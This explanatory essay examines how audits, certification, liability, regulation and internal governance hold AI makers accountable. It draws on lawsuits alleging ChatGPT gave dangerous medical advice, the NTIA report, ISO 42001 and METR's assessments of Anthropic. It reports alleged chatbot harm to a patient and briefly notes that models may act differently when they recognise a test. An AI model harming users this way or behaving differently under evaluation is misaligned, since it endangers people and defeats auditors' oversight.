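# Accountability for AI harms: how audits and certification work with liability, regulation and internal governance

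## What does accountability for AI harm consist of?

When an AI system injures someone, several institutions can hold its maker accountable. Courts can order the company to pay, and regulators can fine it or restrict the product. Insurers can raise the company's premiums. Managers inside the company can withdraw the system, and outside auditors can examine it and report what they find. These institutions have different powers and information, and much of the policy debate is about how to combine them.

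Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he had spent months asking the chatbot about his symptoms, and it advised him to rest in a recliner and limit his movement. On July 13, 2025, he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots in the lungs), which his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused. He alleges that hours earlier ChatGPT had told him that a tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous". His lawyers also say that the chatbot gave fewer reminders to see a doctor as his exchanges with it grew longer. A test made up of short, single questions could easily miss that pattern.

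These are a plaintiff's allegations, not findings. OpenAI says it does not intend its chatbot to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). In May 2026 the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, also sued OpenAI, blaming his overdose on ChatGPT's advice about mixing drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

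If Winters is right about what happened, both he and state governments could hold OpenAI accountable through the courts. Winters wants damages and an order compelling better safeguards. His lawyers list eight causes of action in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, including negligence and violations of California's consumer protection and privacy laws. At least eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their own consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), and they count dangerous medical advice among the harms. The sums in such state cases can be much larger than one patient's claim. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion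 settlement over children's safety.

Other parties have less visible roles. An insurer that had sold OpenAI liability cover would have to decide whether to pay and on what terms to renew. People inside the company could have held the model back, but Winters alleges that executives and engineers bypassed established testing protocols to release it in May 2024.

OpenAI's *Trust Portal* also lists several certificates from outside bodies for information security and privacy, including one under the international standard ISO 27001 that covers its programming interface and the Enterprise and Edu versions of ChatGPT. An independent auditor has also reported on its controls for security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. None of these assessments covers the quality of medical advice. A company's chatbot can therefore give dangerous answers even when its certificates are valid and its auditors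 have made no mistakes.

### What makes a relation one of accountability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained in 2007 that "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* proposed a narrower meaning that scholars have since applied to AI. An actor is accountable when it has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, for example. It need not be the actor's employer or owner, which matters here because people harmed by a chatbot are usually neither.

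Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires that the actor could face consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, but Bovens argues that without the possibility of a sanction, the actor is merely volunteering information. The sanction need not be imposed. Bovens prefers the broader word "consequences", because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still win redress, and bad publicity can end a career. Openness alone does not qualify as accountability, because publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise it.

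Winters's lawsuit has every element of accountability. The company must respond to the claim, and a court can question its conduct, rule on it, and make the company pay or change the product. A voluntary audit has only some of these elements. The company explains itself to an auditor, who asks questions, reports a finding and may pass judgement. But the auditor cannot fine the company, make it pay the patient's hospital bills or take the chatbot off the market. A certifier can go slightly further by refusing or withdrawing a certificate, which may lose the company some customers but does not compensate the injured person.

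Bovens describes the same limit in public audit offices, which expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Instead, parliament puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency. On this account, an audit can still contribute to accountability if someone with power receives the finding and acts on it. Access to findings can be limited, however. OpenAI makes its latest auditor's report on security and privacy available to authenticated users of its portal, so members of the public can't automatically read it.

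A defender of audits could reply that companies improve their products before the auditor arrives. Bovens accepts that, in general, actors anticipate bad evaluations and adjust. But this depends on a bad evaluation having consequences they fear.

Two further problems from Bovens's article also apply to AI. One is "many hands", where outsiders struggle to work out who inside an organisation contributed what. A claimant can get around this by treating the organisation as a single actor, pursuing its head, or trying to judge each person by their own contribution. Winters does all three. He names three OpenAI entities, the chief executive Sam Altman, and up to ten employees and ten investors he cannot yet identify. He does not sue Microsoft, although his lawyers describe it as the supplier of the computing infrastructure on which OpenAI built the model.

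The other problem, "many eyes", is that forums apply different criteria to the same conduct, so satisfying one does not guarantee satisfying another. For example, an auditor who asks whether OpenAI protects customer data and a jury that asks whether it took care over medical advice could both be right even if they reached opposite conclusions.

### The tools and their names

Assurance covers any check that gives other people justified confidence in a claim about an AI system or its maker. In a first-party check, the company examines itself. In a second-party check, a customer examines the company or hires someone to do so. In a third-party check, a body independent of both examines the company, although the company often pays for it.

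An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a named standard. Accreditation is official recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent. Intercom's *Building trust through responsible AI* describes how the company, which sells customer service software, obtained a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Schellman, a firm accredited by the North American body ANAB, carried out the audit. ANAB's accreditation covers Schellman's competence and does not cover Intercom's chatbot.

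Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. Under negligence, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they do not have to show carelessness, but they must still show that the product caused the harm and, in most product cases, that it was defective. A negligence case over an AI system's medical advice would depend partly on what testing a careful developer would have done, and an audit report is evidence about that. The report is less directly relevant to a strict liability claim, because a careful company can still lose.

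Enforcement means a public authority investigates and penalises breaches of the law without waiting for a victim to sue. Internal governance covers the company's own rules and who decides what, such as who tests a model, who may stop a release and what the board is told.

| Tool | When it acts | Who starts it | What it finds out | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | Before and after harm | Managers, staff or the board | Potentially anything the company knows | Delay, redesign or withdrawal of the system; discipline of staff |
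| Third-party audit | Mostly before harm, sometimes after an incident | Usually the company; sometimes a customer or a regulator | Whether the system or organisation meets stated criteria | Nothing directly; others may act on the finding |
| Certification | Before harm, with later renewals | The company that wants the certificate | Whether the system or organisation meets a named standard | Refusal or withdrawal of the certificate |
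| Regulatory enforcement | Before harm where the law requires approval or inspection; otherwise after a breach | A public authority | Whether the company broke a legal rule | Fines, orders and bans; in some cases, money for victims |
| Private lawsuit | Almost always after harm | The injured person or their family | What happened in a particular case, and who is legally responsible | Damages; a court order to change conduct |
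| Insurance | Before harm, when setting terms; after it, when paying claims | The company that buys cover | How likely and how costly claims are | Premiums, exclusions and conditions; payment of covered claims |

Only a lawsuit lets an injured person demand an answer without first persuading an institution to take an interest, but it comes too late to prevent that person's injury. Audits and certification can catch a fault before anyone is hurt, but they depend on others to act on it.

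### The accountability chain

In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) issued the first full official statement in the United States that audits are one tool among several. The NTIA is the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Its definition of assurance drew on a 2021 roadmap for AI assurance from Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The NTIA had asked the public 34 questions in April 2023 and received more than 1,440 comments. About 1,250 came from individuals and roughly 175 from organisations, nearly half of them in industry.

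The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) describes accountability as a chain. First, companies disclose facts about a system, document how they built it, and give outsiders access. This information makes independent evaluation possible, including audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The evaluations then inform consequences, which come from liability, regulation and the market. Goodman calls the information and the evaluations "accountability inputs". Their value depends on what courts, regulators and customers do with them. "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable," Goodman writes, and some commenters took the same view of evaluations. The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability.

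For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the chain would start with conversation logs and records of safety tests. An evaluator could use them to check how the system behaves in long conversations about symptoms, and a court or regulator could use both the records and the evaluation. Without the records, the evaluator, court or regulator would have less evidence to work with. Goodman points out that people often cannot prove that an AI system harmed them, and that people rejected by an employer or lender may never learn that one was involved. Good records can also help a company show that it behaved responsibly. Goodman thinks the needs of people bringing legal claims should in turn shape what companies document and what auditors examine.

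Existing law already supplies some of the consequences. Goodman cites a 2015 case in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, pursued the sellers of phone apps that supposedly detected melanoma from photographs. The settlement barred them from making deceptive health claims. But the report is much more detailed about producing evidence than about making anyone act on it, and Goodman treats the design of AI liability as largely outside its scope.

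The eight recommendations lean the same way and are fairly definite on audits. Federal agencies should help write guidelines for audits and auditors, and should require independent evaluations and government inspections of high-risk systems where needed, in some cases before release. At a minimum, an audit should be able to test a company's claims about a system's fitness for purpose, performance, processes and controls. According to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), Alan Davidson, then head of the NTIA, told reporters that the government should require independent audits of systems that directly affect physical safety or health. He compared them to the financial audits of public companies. A chatbot that diagnoses its users seems a strong candidate for such a required audit.

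Opponents of mandatory audits argued that the field lacked settled standards and that the costs would burden smaller firms. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Certification Working Group replied that this was modest compared with the cost of developing a system. Goodman conceded that auditing every high-risk system might not yet be feasible and that some requirements might need a delayed start, but argued that a legal requirement would speed up the growth of a competent auditing profession. That is plausible, but the quality of the early audits remains uncertain.

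The report recommends further study of liability. Goodman expected courts to work out standards case by case, alongside regulators and legislatures, and proposed that the government convene legal experts and affected communities to advise policymakers. The report leaves open whether liability should be strict or based on fault, whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits, and whether certification should give a company legal protection. It suggests that independent evaluation may need both liability, perhaps for auditors, and protection from liability, perhaps for researchers.

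None of this had legal force, because the NTIA only advises. Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* (2024) identified President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, number 14110, as the way the recommendations might influence federal agencies. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. A further order, whose text CustomsMobile reproduces, required officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's order.

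Federal policy has since moved in another direction. In March 2026 the administration released a National AI Legislative Framework, which Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) describes as a return to a pro-AI stance. The magazine's first takeaway is a clearer definition of prohibited AI-generated content, meant to avoid excessive litigation. Werner's *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications* (2024), which the audit firm BABL AI updated in March 2026, still ranks the NTIA report among the most comprehensive federal efforts on AI accountability. BABL AI has an obvious interest in that view, but the report's description of how the tools connect does not depend on which administration is in office. The states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on their own consumer protection laws rather than waiting for a federal audit regime.

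## What does an audit or certificate of an AI system show?

OpenAI's security and privacy certificates don't show whether ChatGPT gives safe medical advice, because nobody asked the auditors to check. Any audit is limited to the question the auditors were given, what they examined and the evidence they could get at the time.

### What auditors examine

Some auditors test a model's behaviour by giving it questions or tasks, such as a thousand descriptions of symptoms, and scoring the responses. This shows what the model did under test conditions. The product patients use may behave differently, because the company adds instructions, memory and filters, and real conversations can run for months.

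Other auditors study the outcomes of a deployed system. They might have doctors check the medical advice in a sample of real conversations. This evidence is closest to the harm a court would care about, but it exists only once people have used the system, and auditors usually need the company's logs to get it.

Auditors can also examine a company's procedures, such as who approves a release, how staff record failed tests and what happens to complaints. Good procedures should help with future products, which a test of one model can't do. But a company can follow its procedures and still release a dangerous product.

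An auditor can easily examine one thing and draw conclusions about another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "abstraction error". For example, an auditor might test a company's public chatbot thoroughly and conclude that the company is safe, when the greater danger comes from a more capable model that only the company's staff use.

### How an audit works, and how it can fail

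The auditor and the company or other client first agree on the scope: which version of the system, which uses, which risks and which dates. An audit might cover single medical questions, for example, but not months-long exchanges like Scott Winters's. A narrow scope is legitimate if readers know about it, but the result is worthless or even harmful if they take it as a verdict on the whole product. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers can substantially influence the scope and timing of assessments that involve non-public information.

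The auditor then needs criteria, which might come from a law, a published standard or the company's own policy. If the criterion is that safeguards should be "appropriate", almost any evidence will satisfy it, and a company can easily comply with its own policy if that policy demands little. For some of the most serious risks, criteria barely exist. Ajeya Cotra works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims about that risk that an auditor could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure it.

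What an audit can show also depends on the auditor's access. An auditor might get only the public product, or might also inspect the model's internal workings, read training records and meeting minutes, and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and public products. Some assessors get more access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report. But even an auditor with generous access can be misled when the company chooses what to hand over and the auditor can't tell what is missing. After that review, METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

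Once the auditor has access, it gathers evidence by running tests, reading records and interviewing people. The evidence can be too thin or unrepresentative, and some models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The auditor may also have to rely on what the company says. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, part of its confidence in its conclusion came from OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist". If any of those answers had been wrong, that part of the conclusion would have been unsupported.

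The finding compares the evidence with the criteria. A careful auditor reports separately on whether a company's claim is true and whether the company has shown it to be true, a distinction that a simple pass or fail would hide. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development. Anthropic had argued that the risk of this leading to catastrophe was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It found the report's own case inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

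Readers of an audit report may see much less than the auditor did. Brundage and colleagues want every report to set out its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full text, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. That seems a reasonable compromise between informing the public and protecting trade secrets and security details. But it fails if the company can remove the unfavourable parts or publishes only the word "passed".

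The last step of an audit is follow-up, in which the company should fix the faults and the auditor should check the repairs. The evidence on whether companies change their conduct after audits is mixed. Brundage and colleagues point out that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or people start using it differently. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when those assumptions stop holding.

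### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known certificate for AI covers an organisation's procedures. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation manages its AI.

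To comply, an organisation must decide which of its activities the management system covers and put people in charge. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and decide how to treat those risks. It must also run internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality, documentation and the reporting of incidents. The organisation may leave some out, but it must justify doing so.

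A certifier usually works in two stages. Its auditors first read the organisation's documents and judge whether it is ready for the second stage. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with at least one shorter audit in each year between certification and renewal.

Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. These include what auditors need to know about AI and how certifiers should calculate the time an audit needs. Accreditation bodies can use the standard to assess certifiers, which should make it harder for unqualified firms to sell quick certificates, although it doesn't change what a certificate covers.

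Neither standard sets a minimum accuracy for a chatbot or a maximum rate of dangerous answers. The organisation chooses its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept, within the law. If the maker of a medical chatbot applied for a certificate, the certifier would check whether the company had assessed the risk of bad advice, chosen safeguards and recorded its reasons, but would not have to ask the chatbot any medical questions. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's products or departments. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certified companies to put the certifier's mark on a product, or to use it in any other way that suggests the product conforms to a standard.

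Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In August 2026 it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) for chemical and biological risks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Auditors who sample procedures have no particular reason to come across a fault in one filter, so the gap doesn't mean that the certifier did a poor job.

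A business customer still learns from the certificate that somebody at the supplier is responsible for AI risks and that the supplier keeps records that could matter in a lawsuit. But a patient deciding whether to trust a chatbot's advice learns almost nothing from it.

### Examining procedures and outcomes together

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University try to connect audits of procedures with tests of systems, which they observe researchers have studied but rarely linked. Their prototype has four parts. A responsibility matrix records who should do what at each stage of a system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring. An interview protocol gives the assessor questions for each group, including leaders, developers, users and the people the system affects. A maturity matrix describes good practice at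 each stage, and the assessor uses it to rate both the process and the results. Finally, the assessor uses a report template, modelled on business accounting, to arrive at recommendations.

The team uses "audit" only for a check on outcomes that usually comes after deployment and looks for failures. It calls its own method "assurance" because the assessor also examines the process, can start earlier and tries to help the organisation improve. But it defines "third-party" loosely, as anyone outside the group that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department might qualify.

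The researchers tried the method on a tool that a large private firm used to tag business documents and on a system that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. The method revealed problems specific to each system, and the researchers found it usable in both organisations. They also learned that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

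These results are encouraging, but the test was small. The researchers ran the pilots themselves, so the test doesn't show whether other assessors would reach the same findings, and the experts could judge only how useful the method seemed. Kim and colleagues assume that better scores on process lead to better outcomes. They describe this as a widely accepted premise and say that proving it would take long studies across many fields. Certificates for management systems rest on much the same premise.

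### Four levels of assurance

The Carnegie Mellon method assumes that the organisation cooperates, but auditors of the most advanced AI companies have to consider that the company might mislead them. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to express how much confidence an audit can justify. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Some of his co-authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, including METR, so they have a professional interest in the idea as well as relevant experience.

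They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI generally, and describe it as the peak of current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company gives them, and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. They might find that a chatbot resists most attempts to extract instructions for a weapon, but they can't rule out that the company withheld an unfavourable test result or that the main risk lies in a system outside the audit.

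AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. Auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's own claims and assess risks across the whole company. Depending on the audit, they might interview staff and examine a model's internals, training processes, governance records and how the company divides computing power between projects. With that access, auditors would be more likely to find a dangerous internal system or a safety team that managers ignore, though they still could not rule out determined deception by the company.

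At AAL-3, auditors would rely on fewer assumptions and would examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. They could rule out "materially significant deception" by the company only at AAL-4. For that, they would presumably need a way to establish that the company's records are complete, for example that it has not hidden a large training run. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and they call for research and early pilots.

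So no auditor can currently certify that a frontier AI company is telling the truth about everything important. A court or regulator that receives an audit report should therefore ask what the auditors accepted without checking, as well as what they concluded.

Audit practice in 2026 is uneven. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and note that the public often can't tell whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. However, some assessments have become broader. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered risks from the AI agents they use internally. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

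### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR could not give the same assurance in November 2026, when it published a much deeper study of one company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concerns how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the change comes from AI doing the research.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met under two conditions. First, Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it is plausible that AI is the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

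METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff studying Anthropic between mid-August and late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as calling this access "unprecedented". METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

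*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR's access looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but the study covered one question rather than the company's risks as a whole.

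**Findings.** Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The estimates vary a good deal:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
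|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other analytical assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

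METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may not work.

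Coverage did not always include the qualifications. The summary of an Associated Press story in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted that the finding concerned well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), however, notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the results may not carry over to more complex work.

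Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. As a result, readers cannot check the analysis behind one of the most consequential conclusions, that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

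METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It did so and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued, plausibly, that the details were commercially sensitive. METR also noted that criticising redactions might lead companies to refuse it access in future, and readers cannot tell whether that risk affected what it wrote.

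Alongside the assessment, METR published a separate review of what Anthropic's August risk report said on the subject. The public version described a significant speed-up of Anthropic's research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

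METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders could not have found the difference between the two versions without access to the private one, which is a good argument for this kind of audit. The numbers are less useful for judging whether Anthropic crossed its threshold of two, which falls in the middle of METR's range of uncertainty. METR's baseline may also differ from the one in Anthropic's policy, which refers to the fastest sustained rate in an earlier period. Cotra concluded from the public report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but she had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

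On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The redacted evidence remains private. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the full report, which METR has no right to publish.

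While the assessment was under way, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team wider, "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

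## Do audits and certificates reduce harm?

METR's assessment of Anthropic was unusually deep, but it can't show whether audits make anyone safer. To find that out, researchers need to put similar organisations under different audit rules and measure the harm itself. The best experiment of this kind involved factories in India.

### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required audits of highly polluting factories since 1996. Each plant in the trial hired and paid a private firm, whose staff were supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The written rules included good safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose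 its certification.

In practice, plants could shop around for an auditor who would report what they wanted, and an audit firm known to be strict would lose business. This is the "auditee pays" problem. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were apparently skipping some measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely read them.

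Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether better incentives would produce better audits. Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other plants kept the old system.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the plant had no say over the auditor's pay. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

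Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare how honest the auditors were under each system:

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
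| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, although auditors under the new rules still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. Better firms joining the scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

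Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. These plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened plants with closure or cut off their utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

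The pollution result is less secure than the honesty result. Part of it comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and the estimate shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They also warn that the benefits might fade after two years, for example if the re-checkers began to collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

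Every plant in the trial was supposed to have audits, so the experiment compares two ways of running an audit system rather than audits with no audits. It still shows that an audit system can look respectable for more than a decade while giving the regulator very little reliable information.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. These employers must commission an independent audit of the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that it is in use.

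The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40/50, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to look for these audits as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer's website and online profiles. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Most of the sampled employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the rate may differ among other employers.

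These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools at all. Others may have decided that the law doesn't cover them, since it applies only when a tool counts for more than any other factor, overrules other factors, or makes the decision alone. The employer makes that judgement and outsiders can't check it, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

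Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A lawyer might well advise this, because an unfavourable result could help a rejected applicant sue. If employers mostly publish good results, the tools will look better to applicants than they are.

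*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits, from 44 reports published by early November 2024. The results look worse, with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on civil rights, but they published their data and code.

They also found that many audits could not have detected discrimination reliably. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when they have too few real applicants, and some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, so their results have no clear connection to how the tool treats real people. One auditing firm declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick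 and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

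Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took those 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the ACLU. Even a perfect review of those companies would therefore have missed every employer that had not published an audit. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

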